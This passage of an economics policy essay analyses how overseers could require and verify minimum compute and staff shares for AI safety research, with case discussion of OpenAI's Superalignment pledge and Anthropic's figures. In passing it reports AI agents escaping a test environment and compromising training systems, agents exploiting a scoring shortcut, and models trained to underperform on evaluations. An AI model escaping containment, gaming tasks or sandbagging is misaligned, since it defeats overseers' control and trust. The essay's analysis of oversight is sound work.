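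How far it can cut depends on how easily compute replaces staff. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per worker. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to AI research, which with equal weights is

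output = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes √(K·L). The table starts from 10 units of each and raises compute to 20.

| σ | Output if staff effort stays at 10 | Staff effort that keeps output at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 15 | 0 |
| 2.58 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 | 10 |

If compute and staff are perfect substitutes, the developer could replace the whole team with chips. Any cut in staff reduces output if the two must be used in fixed proportions, and extra chips are then useless unless the developer also hires.

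Whether the developer wants to cut staff depends on why it does safety work. If it wants just enough to pass a regulator's test or reassure a customer, it has a fixed output target and will cut staff in every row except the last. If it values each further improvement, more chips give it a reason to add people by making each researcher more productive, but they also make the next improvement less valuable. If the developer values safety output by its square root, as in the 100-unit example, and staff effort has a constant cost, it adds people when σ is below 2. It raises staff effort to about 12.6 at σ = 1 and cuts it only to about 9 at σ = 2.58.

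So the overseer is most at risk from a developer that works to a fixed level. Redwood Research expects outside pressure to produce roughly this behaviour.

A rule on headcount alone has the opposite weakness, since the developer can hold back chips. Even a rule on both inputs doesn't control how effective the staff are, and ten researchers who are half as effective supply only 5 units of staff effort. An overseer who trusts the head of safety can instead set a total budget and let that person choose the mix. With 30 units to spend, 15 units each of compute and staff give an output of 15, compared with 14.1 from 20 units of compute and 10 of staff.

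### How easily chips replace researchers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, so they looked at how far the companies' ratio of compute to staff rose in response. Their estimate is the 2.58 in the table, which means compute and staff replace each other easily.

Their second estimate supports the opposite conclusion. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and those experiments use more chips every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and staff must be used in fixed proportions. The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. They also had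 no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings inconclusive. The ideal test would give teams random amounts of staff and compute, but that is expensive. They suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The table implies that the answers would be hard to interpret, because doubling compute raises output by 47 percent at σ = 2.58 and 41 percent at σ = 1, and few managers can guess that precisely. Managers could probably tell an overseer, though, whether extra chips would be nearly useless without extra people.

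All this evidence concerns AI research in general. Safety projects probably vary a lot in how far staff can substitute for compute. A researcher with a new idea about training can often use less compute by designing a careful experiment on a small model, but someone testing whether the newest model would sabotage its monitors has to run that model.

### Spending, and what safety teams lack

Like Z.ai, the Chinese developer MiniMax spends much more on compute than on people. In the first three quarters of 2025, it spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on all its staff, according to Epoch AI. An older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training models. Compute is also growing faster than staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the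 third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. Estimates of recent headcount growth at leading developers are two- to threefold.

These ratios affect how easily a developer can get around a compute rule. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more of it. If three quarters of the spending goes to compute and σ is 1, output is proportional to K^(3/4)·L^(1/4). A developer that doubles compute can then cut staff effort by seven eighths and keep output unchanged. If only a quarter of the spending goes to compute, the same doubling lets the developer cut staff effort by only about a fifth. A compute rule is therefore harder to get around in safety work that relies mainly on people. None of these accounts separates safety from capability, so nobody outside the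 companies knows which case is closer to actual safety work.

The evidence on shortages is mixed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic) describes human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Senior people seem especially scarce. Many junior researchers want to enter the field, but even organisations with money lack experienced staff to supervise them.

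Outside testers more often complain about a lack of chips and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some had days rather than weeks to study a model before release. They often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit, while larger tests use more and more compute. A safety team inside a developer can also run short of chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did when the company refused its requests. An overseer shouldn't assume that the same input is scarce everywhere.

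### Separate safety jobs or safety in every job

Holmstrom and Milgrom also model how an employer should divide many tasks, some easy to measure and some hard, between two equally able employees. In their model, the best plan never makes both responsible for the same task, because anyone whose pay depends on a noisy result bears risk. In the earlier one-task example, a reward of 0.5 had a risk cost of 0.125. If two people shared that task and each needed the same reward, the risk cost would double without any more work getting done.

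The best plan gives one employee all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards. The other gets the hard-to-measure tasks, weaker rewards and a lighter workload. If those tasks have no useful measure, the second employee should have flat pay. At an AI developer, capability researchers could earn bonuses for results while safety researchers received salaries that didn't depend on test scores. This counts against making safety part of everyone's job, which Anthropic says it does in all its key teams.

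But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. A factory can't make one worker responsible for output and another for quality when both depend on how the same person does the job. Similarly, the people who train an AI model shape its behavior by choosing its data and what the training rewards. A separate safety team may only be able to test the trained model, and may know too little about the training to work out why the model failed.

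Testing just before release can also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could cause harm before then, during training or internal tests. After its models escaped a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

A developer can get much of the benefit of both arrangements by placing safety researchers in the training teams while the head of safety decides their pay, their promotions and how many chips they get. People who have no stake in the launch should still make the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough.

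Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, finds that firms narrow jobs to stop workers from concentrating on well-rewarded tasks, but have less reason to do so when workers hold themselves to moral standards.

### Staff who care about safety

Many safety researchers would do some of the work without a bonus because they want it to succeed. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model this with a worker who chooses effort e, which is also the probability that a project succeeds. Effort costs the worker ½e². Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, apart from any pay. If the employer offers a bonus b for success, the worker chooses

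e = b + θ

When the worker has no attractive outside offer, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ is larger than π. With π = 0.6, a worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and exerts effort of 0.3. A worker with θ = 0.2 gets a smaller bonus of 0.2 but exerts more effort, 0.4.

The employer can pay a bonus only for a success it can see, so if a safety project's success is invisible, the bonus has to be zero. The first worker then does nothing, while the second still works at 0.2. When results are hidden, choosing motivated people can therefore achieve more than any bonus. Besley and Ghatak assume that the employer can tell who is motivated, which is harder in practice because every applicant for a safety job can claim to care about safety.

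Motivation also depends on the mission. Someone who joined to prevent a loss of control over AI may put little extra effort into making a chatbot more polite. Besley and Ghatak show that workers who share their employer's mission work harder for smaller bonuses, but a change of leadership can demotivate them. Shared commitment can also make an organisation conservative, so a safety team may keep working on a favourite idea despite new evidence against it.

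Outside offers reduce the savings. If the motivated worker in the example can get 0.125 elsewhere, the bonus has to rise from 0.2 to 0.3. If nobody can measure a safety researcher's success, the developer has to raise the salary instead. The competing offer may come from the developer's own capability teams, which want many of the same skills.

A flat salary doesn't remove the reward for capability work if promotion depends on launches and benchmark results. Prestige has a similar effect, since a new method brings more recognition than years of maintaining a reliable monitor usually do. According to MIT Sloan, Holmström stressed that employees want to be appreciated and that much besides pay for performance matters. A developer could promote safety researchers to the same ranks as capability researchers and have experienced colleagues judge several years of their work. Colleagues have biases,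 but they can recognise careless work that an outside overseer would miss.

### When AI systems do the research

AI agents can plan and run experiments with little help, so a lab can use them to replace some staff time with compute. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The score runs from 0, no better than the weak model, to 1, as good as training on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total and costing about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

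AI agents already do much of the work at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Epoch AI finds that this spending has recently been doubling about every month.

Agents now do some of the work that staff used to do, and a developer can log every agent-hour, so a rule on compute covers that work. But agents also make a compute quota easier to fill. A developer that once needed researchers to keep 20 units of compute busy can now leave agents running experiments overnight, whether or not anyone needs the results.

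The overseer can't tell from the logs whether the research is any good. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct, and used this shortcut instead of solving the intended problem. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

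These failures were fairly easy to find because results on the problem could be scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and that people make systematic errors when judging it. Capability research generally gets quick feedback from benchmarks, but nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves. When agents are trained to satisfy human reviewers, the errors that remain are mostly the ones those reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred reports that agree may be little more reliable than one.

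Agents could also change which safety problems get attention. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The tests covered failures with public benchmarks, such as deception and giving in to users who try to bypass a model's safeguards. A developer that fills its safety quota with agent-hours will probably favour problems that already have such benchmarks.

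Wen and colleagues hope that agents will take over well-specified problems and free people for vaguer, riskier work. This works only if the developer keeps those people in safety. If it moves them to capability work, compute rises and staff effort falls, as in the example with 20 units and 5.

### Idle chips and refused requests

Idle chips and refused requests give reason to doubt the overall target, but they can also show that a team has too many or too few chips for its staff. In the example with 20 units of compute and 5 of staff, another unit of staff effort raises output by about 0.95 and another unit of compute raises it by only 0.25, so giving that team more chips would achieve little.

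Some idle time is normal because researchers lose chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments, as Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. An overseer should therefore compare the safety team's idle time with that of capability teams doing similar experiments. Now that agents can use up a compute quota, a fully used quota is weaker evidence that the team has enough staff for its compute. If the team is short of people, the overseer may instead find unread agent reports piling up.

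Refusals can also be misleading, because a team may stop asking once it expects to be refused. The overseer should therefore ask researchers which experiments they gave up on before making a request. It should also ask what the team would do with the same sum spent on chips or on people. Asking about doubling each input can hide an imbalance. When σ is 1, doubling either one raises output by 41 percent whatever the current mix, but in this example doubling the chips costs four times as much as doubling the staff.

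## Writing a minimum share that can be checked

OpenAI's promise of July 2023 is the best-known minimum share for AI safety. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI has broken the promise, because the company never settled what the 20 percent was a share of or when the compute was due.

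### What happened to the 20 percent

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work agreed it never got close to a fifth of the compute. Its chips came from the company's ordinary research budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between revisions, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the chip shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In 2026, The New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent.

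Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike made much the same complaint publicly when he resigned, and Saunders (2024), a former employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had left after struggling to get resources. Kahn's sources disagreed mainly about timing. Five said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when the board fired and then reinstated chief executive Sam Altman. Another said it had existed from the beginning.

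In July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024) asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI promised to uphold the commitment "over multiple years", so it did not have to give a figure. Altman then wrote in a post, reproduced by NDTV, that the commitment covered safety efforts across the entire company. OpenAI told the senators in its letter that it had always meant the commitment that way.

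The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the promise was for aligning superintelligent systems, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Counting all of the company's safety work makes the promise much easier to keep.

The total and the period were even less clear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the fourth year. The senators asked about a share of all of OpenAI's computing resources, but the company had promised a share only of what it had secured by July 2023.

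Suppose a developer has 100 chips when it makes such a pledge and doubles that number every year. The figures in the table are in chip-years (one chip running for one year).

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of all chips, every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20 percent of the original chips, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
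| 5 percent of the original chips, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1 percent of the original chips for three years, the rest in year 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading gives safety fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. Under the last reading, a team that got 1 percent in its first year would have no grounds for complaint and couldn't prove a breach until the fourth year ended, which for OpenAI's pledge is July 2027.

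### Who decides what the pledge leaves out

Economists call an agreement that doesn't cover every situation an *incomplete contract*. Nearly all long agreements are incomplete, because nobody can list every situation in advance. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that what matters then is who has *residual control*, the right to decide how to use an asset in cases the contract doesn't cover. They define ownership as this right. At OpenAI, senior managers had residual control over the chips. When the pledge was unclear or a request came in between budgets, the managers deciding also had to find chips for products and for training new models.

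Control of the chips also affects how much a safety team prepares in advance. Suppose the team can choose an amount i of preparation for an experiment. The effort reduces the team's net gain by ½i², and the preparation adds i to the experiment's value if the team gets the chips. If the team controls the chips, it chooses i = 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If managers control them, they can wait until the team has prepared and then ask for something in exchange for the chips, such as help with a product launch. A team that expects to lose half the value this way chooses only i = 0.5, and the joint gain of the team and managers falls to 0.375.

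If the safety team has control, capability researchers will likewise prepare less for experiments that depend on those chips. In Grossman and Hart's theory, control should go to the side whose preparation matters more. For chips that a pledge has set aside for safety research, that is probably the safety team.

Whoever has residual control over chips also decides where they go when a rule blocks one of their uses. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, training experiments with other classes of model used 17.2 percent more chips the following week, which offset about 85 percent of the fall in Astra's chip use, according to OpenAI. The company also had anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the chips. An overseer who wants the freed chips to go to safety has to put that in writing, because otherwise the developer will put them to whichever remaining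 use it values most.

### Promises that no court enforces

Even a carefully written pledge will depend partly on trust, because a judge can't tell good safety research from bad much better than a regulator can. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002) studies *relational contracts*, informal agreements that last only while both sides expect to gain more from future dealings than from breaking their word today. OpenAI's pledge was close to a relational contract. Its safety researchers had no practical way to sue for the chips they had been promised, but they could resign and complain in public, and several did.

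The 100-unit example gives an idea of how much future goodwill such a promise needs. The developer loses about 0.32 a year by putting 20 units into safety instead of the 10 it prefers. Suppose that being trusted is worth g a year to the developer, that it values each year 80 percent as much as the year before, and that outsiders take T years to discover a breach. A developer that breaks the promise saves 0.32 every year, keeps the goodwill until year T and then loses it for good. Keeping the promise is better if

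g × 0.8^T ≥ 0.32

g has to be at least 0.34 if outsiders can check every quarter, 0.40 if they can check every year, and 0.78 if they have to wait four years. A reputation that can support a promise with a short deadline therefore may not support one with a long deadline.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also show that ownership affects how tempting it is to break an informal promise. If the safety team already controls its chips, managers have to take them back to break the promise, which people will notice, whereas with a general pool they only have to refuse a request. An overseer can therefore put control of the chips in writing and rely on informal promises for the quality of the research.

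A promise like this also depends on someone inside the company who can insist on it. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, and he never returned to work after the failed attempt to remove Altman. If a commitment can end when an executive leaves, the board should probably take it over or put it in a contract with someone outside the company.

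### Clauses for a pledge

The table gives example clauses that would have settled most of the arguments about OpenAI's pledge. A board or regulator might reasonably choose different terms.

| Clause | Example of wording that someone could check |
|---|---|
| Total | All chip-hours available to the developer in the period, on chips it owns or rents, in H100-equivalents |
| Period | The share applies every quarter, and the developer makes up any shortfall in the next quarter |
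| Use | Only chip-hours that ran a safety job count, so chips that sat reserved or idle don't |
| Qualifying work | A written list of activities, with doubtful projects counted as capability work |
| Existing work | A figure for the safety work the developer already does, and a statement of whether it counts |
| Control | The head of safety assigns the chips, and only the board can take them back |
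| Staff | A minimum number of experienced researchers who work full-time on safety |
| Reporting | The developer publishes the share every quarter, with its method of counting |
| Changes | Before changing a definition, the developer publishes figures under the old and new versions |

The total has to include every chip, because otherwise a developer can keep the promised share on the chips it lists and use the rest for capability work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers hidden compute a weakness of essentially any scheme for slowing AI development. A pledge also needs audits and a penalty for missing the share.

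The clause defining which work counts as safety is the hardest to write. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the 20 percent overhead applies only to the work that the system covers. A developer that monitored all its capability research this way and did no safety research could still report that 16.7 percent of its research compute went to safety. The monitoring may well be worth having, but it doesn't solve any of the open problems that OpenAI's pledge was about. A pledge should probably set separate minimums for monitoring and safety research.

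Another doubtful case comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was hardening its training systems after its agents had compromised them. For about two and a half weeks, most of the chips in its Astra-class training experiments went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures. Those runs made training safer but were probably also necessary before normal training could resume, so they could reasonably be counted as either safety or capability work.

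Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful work as capability work. Their subject is caps on capability research, but a minimum share for safety has the same problem, since under either rule the developer gains by calling its capability work something else. They think wrongly counting a harmless project as capability work does much less damage than wrongly exempting one that speeds up AI progress. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would, they note, be simple and hard to game, and they make exceptions only because safety research and public access to models are useful. If the exceptions prove too hard to judge, they would consider removing the one for narrow safety work.

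*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) is equally strict. It counts compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also improves safety. This would exclude a lot of real safety research because of spillover. Suppose a developer does 20 units of safety work, and a quarter of it also makes the model more capable. Under the strict definition, the developer can report only 15. An overseer who wants those 20 units should set the minimum at 15, but the developer then has a reason to drop the other 5, since they don't count. A strict definition makes relabelling harder but distorts the developer's choice of projects.

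Larsen and Dean propose a cap on capability compute, with 15 percent as their main example, instead of a minimum for safety. In their invented example company, capability research falls from 64 percent of compute to 19 percent. Customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent, while research without significant capability effects rises only from 4 to 11 percent. A cap suits an overseer who mainly wants to slow capability work, but one who wants safety research also needs a minimum, because under a cap alone the developer could give all the freed compute to customers.

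### Requiring publication

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to avoid most of the definition problem. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. They would have to publish the code and results of their safety research. They could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

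The customer minimum prevents the developer from taking all the added safety compute from customers. Without it, a developer at Gan's full-speed division could raise safety from 5 to 25 percent by cutting customers from 45 to 25 percent, and leave capability research unchanged. The customer minimum also has a loophole, because an outside company could use its access to a model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

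Requiring developers to publish the research in their safety quota is supposed to make it pointless to relabel capability research as safety research. A developer that does so pays for all the compute, but its rivals can read and use the results. The auditor then mainly has to check that the developer published the research, rather than decide whether it is really about safety. The AI Futures Project expects that decision to be very difficult, since most research will probably be a mixture of the two.

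How well this works depends on k, the fraction of an advance's value that the developer loses by publishing it. In the earlier 100-unit example with a minimum of 20, the developer relabels 10 of the 20 units if nothing has to be public. If k is 0.2, it relabels about 5.4 units. Once k reaches one third, it relabels nothing, because the last unit of published capability work is then worth no more to the developer than the last unit of safety work.

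A stricter limit on capability research needs a larger k. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, the developer has 25 units for safety and only 5 for capability. With the weights in the example, another unit of capability work is then worth 6.7 times as much to it as another unit of safety work, and publication has to destroy 85 percent of the capability work's value to prevent all relabelling. The exact figure depends on invented weights, but a stricter limit should generally need a larger k, because a developer with very little room for capability research will be most tempted to do more of it under another label.

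The value of k also varies between projects. If a developer published a general method for training models more cheaply, rivals could copy it within weeks, and the developer would lose most of its advantage. A fix for a problem in the developer's own training code may be useless to anyone else, so the developer could still count this kind of capability work toward a safety quota that requires publication.

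The AI Futures Project seems aware that publication may not deter everything, so it would begin with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that the overseer could accept the result even if all of it effectively went to capability research. Developers would publish all results and code, except code in categories approved beforehand, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability progress became public. Once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, the minimum would rise to around 25 percent. The AI Futures Project also recommends that governments and companies try a minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, partly to work out the details of the publication rule.

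Publication also helps with an incomplete contract by letting more people interpret its rules. An evaluator at METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, describes the usual alternative in the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify in advance how each question to a company was relevant to the risk, and lawyers and press officers went through the answers before METR received them. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss what the companies had told them. A friend of the evaluator criticized this process for relying on companies to report the weaknesses they knew of.

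The evaluator argues that if all AI research were published, a rule would not have to specify every edge case, because outside experts could see when a company violated the rule's spirit. Researchers at competing companies would be especially useful, since they have the knowledge and a reason to complain. But publishing everything would wipe out much of the companies' intellectual property and give up a large part of the US lead over China. The domestic proposal limits publication to safety research. That would sacrifice much less, but outsiders would see only the work done with the quarter of the compute that the developer has chosen to present as safety work.

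### Letting auditors judge the work

The AI Futures Project considers a second option competitive with publication, in which the developer keeps its safety research private and outside auditors check that the compute goes to safety. The auditors also estimate how much the developer would gain by using any capability insights from that research in its main models, and the government adjusts the minimum based on that estimate.

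This protects secrets and lets safety researchers work with the developer's real systems. But the auditors would have to estimate the commercial value of research results, a judgement that publication was supposed to make unnecessary. They would often have to do this before the developer had tried the results in a large model, and they would know less than the developer's staff.

A publication rule with exceptions also needs auditors, so the two options are more similar than they look. If a developer may withhold code for 40 percent of its safety compute, the deterrent is weaker for that 40 percent, and someone has to judge what that work is for. An overseer could limit the withheld part to, say, a fifth of the quota. Auditors could then examine those projects closely instead of spreading their time over everything.

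### Safety work that needs secret code

Some of the most useful safety research is hard to make public. A test of whether the newest model would sabotage its monitors, for instance, needs the developer's real monitors and code. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies may keep their best code and algorithms out of published experiments to prevent leaks, which would make the research less relevant. Publication can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model got past a monitor would help anyone who wanted to do the same.

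Under a strict rule, a developer would probably run such tests on an older model or leave them out of the quota. Leaving them out would be difficult because, with 70 percent of compute reserved for customers and 25 percent for published work, private safety tests would have to compete with capability research for the last 5 percent.

In the 100-unit example, if publication makes the average project more than a tenth less useful than the work the developer did unprompted, the overseer would have done better to leave the developer alone. But the example has only one developer, and in practice other companies and universities can use published safety research too. For general methods, this could easily make up for the loss. It probably couldn't for tests of one company's unreleased model, so those tests are the best candidates for private review by auditors.

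### Cheap and useless work

Publication discourages a developer from hiding capability research in its safety quota, but it gives the developer no reason to do good safety research. The developer could have AI agents fill the quota with large, repetitive experiments and use its experienced researchers elsewhere. If it published all the code and results, an auditor who checked only for publication would have to approve the work.

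Outsiders would at least be able to see that the work was poor. The developer would care about this only as much as it values their opinion, so this part of the bargain is again a relational contract. Reading so many published results would also be tiring. The overseer could pay outside researchers to grade a random sample of projects, weighted by compute so that the largest experiments are the most likely to be graded. The overseer could then publish the grades or tie a modest payment to them.

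Donating compute avoids the problem more directly. A nonprofit that does only safety research has no reason to waste the chips, and because it controls them, the developer can't quietly take them back for a product launch. But the nonprofit will still lack access to the developer's unreleased models unless the rule provides for it. A sensible minimum might let a developer meet part of its share through donations and require it to do the rest itself, with the staff clause in the table to stop it from leaving all of that work to agents.

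### When meeting the target raises it

A developer that meets its minimum easily shows the overseer that the minimum could be higher. This leads to a problem economists call the *ratchet effect*, best known from Soviet planning. A factory that beat its quota could expect a larger one the next year, so managers held back production. An AI developer that finds a way to do the same safety work using less of its budget has the same reason to keep quiet about it and report exactly the required share.

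Suppose an overseer pays a bonus of b for each unit of safety work above a target. Every year it moves the target by a fraction λ of the gap between the target and the developer's latest result. An extra unit of safety work this year earns b now but raises later targets and so reduces later bonuses. If the developer values each year δ times as much as the one before, the extra unit is worth only

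b × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δλ)

With δ at 0.8 and a target that moves all the way to the latest result, the developer keeps a fifth of the bonus. In the 100-unit example without a ratchet, a payment of 0.056 per unit was enough to hold the developer at 20 units of safety. With this ratchet, the overseer would have to offer 0.28 per unit. If the target moves only halfway to the latest result each year, the developer keeps a third of the bonus, and the overseer would have to offer 0.17.

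Under the AI Futures Project's phase-in, the minimum rises from 5 percent once the early results look good, so a developer that wants to stay at 5 percent has a reason to publish mediocre safety research or let some capability work slip in. The overseer can weaken this ratchet effect by basing the decision on all developers' combined results. If next year's target were the equally weighted average of four developers' results, each would keep four-fifths of its bonus instead of one-fifth, as long as they didn't agree to hold back.

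Another solution is to tie the increases to something other than safety results. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a safety share of 25 percent by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, with further increases as models improve. ptd lists GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. The analogy is loose, and ptd calls the figure a feasible first step that is obviously not enough. The capability trigger is more useful than the figure, because a developer can do excellent safety work without bringing the next increase closer.

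A capability trigger gives the developer a reason to make its models score badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks, which should reveal hidden abilities, and by having AI systems search the developer's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform. A fixed calendar removes that incentive, but the minimum might then rise long before or long after dangerous models arrive.

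An overseer that commits to a schedule in advance gives up the chance to use what it learns later. Gan's results suggest that it loses little by committing to a constant share, unless safety work also speeds up capability. The overseer can still allow for some new evidence by promising to revise the schedule only when independent estimates of the risk or of the value of safety research change, and never because a particular developer found the last target easy.

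## Checking where compute and staff time go

A developer can meet a minimum safety share on paper by relabelling capability work as safety work, so the overseer needs evidence that doesn't rest on the developer's word. Little such evidence exists so far. Most of what outsiders know about safety spending comes from figures that developers chose to publish, and Anthropic's are among the most detailed.

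### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that safety used about 6 percent of the company's research compute. It also covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee the company's AI agents.

Safety's 6 percent share of research compute is for one week in July. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that safety's share was about 12 percent for research done by AI itself. If such research took a quarter of all research compute, safety's share of the rest would have been about 4 percent. Safety research at Anthropic may therefore rely more on AI agents than capability research does.

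Anthropic calls both figures conservative because, whenever compute helped safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability. This choice can matter more than anything else in the estimate. If another 10 percent of research compute served both purposes equally, counting it as safety compute would have raised the safety share from 6 percent to 16 percent.

The estimate also depends on best-effort labels, as Gan points out, and a single week may not be typical. Suppose a developer gives safety 2 percent of its research compute in four ordinary weeks and 22 percent in the week before a release. The average is 6 percent, but no single week is close to that, and a developer that chooses which week to report could choose the one at 22 percent. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two more limits that Anthropic acknowledges: some safety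 research depends more on human expertise than on compute, and no standard method exists for such measurements.

Reporters can also misstate what a percentage measures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. Anthropic had measured the shares of its research compute that went to all safety work. If research took 73 percent of all its compute, 6 percent of research compute would be 4.4 percent of the total.

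Despite these faults, the number could become useful if Anthropic repeats the measurement, as it says it will. A biased measure can still show a trend if the method stays the same.

### What the accounts add

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. A company can be liable for false statements in this filing, so the figures in it are more trustworthy than those in a blog post.

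Anthropic's IPO prospectus is good evidence of its total compute spending. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's earlier outside estimates for research compute and inference in 2025 added up to $6.8 billion, about 7 percent below the filed figure, although the two categories may not match exactly.

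By Gan's reading of the filing, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The filing groups the rest together, including research, model development, internal use and free users. It doesn't list safety separately because Anthropic plans and assesses its pool of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan concludes that developers don't yet keep the accounts an audit of safety spending would need.

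Anthropic also states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company values research compute above what customers would pay for it. If so, the developer gives up more than the market price of each chip-hour it moves from capability research to safety, which makes relabelling more tempting.

The filing gives only a total for staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts it at about 5,300 people at the end of September.

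### What outsiders can count

Outside estimates are best at measuring totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The estimates cover compute used rather than owned because some developers rent most of theirs from cloud companies. But the safety share can't be calculated from these estimates, because Epoch AI adds research, training and inference together.

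Publications are the easiest evidence of the split to collect. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from DeepMind's publications index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share of output was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Finke thought that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic level with OpenAI, although many people in AI safety rank Anthropic first.

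I would be a mistake to move money on the strength of that ranking.
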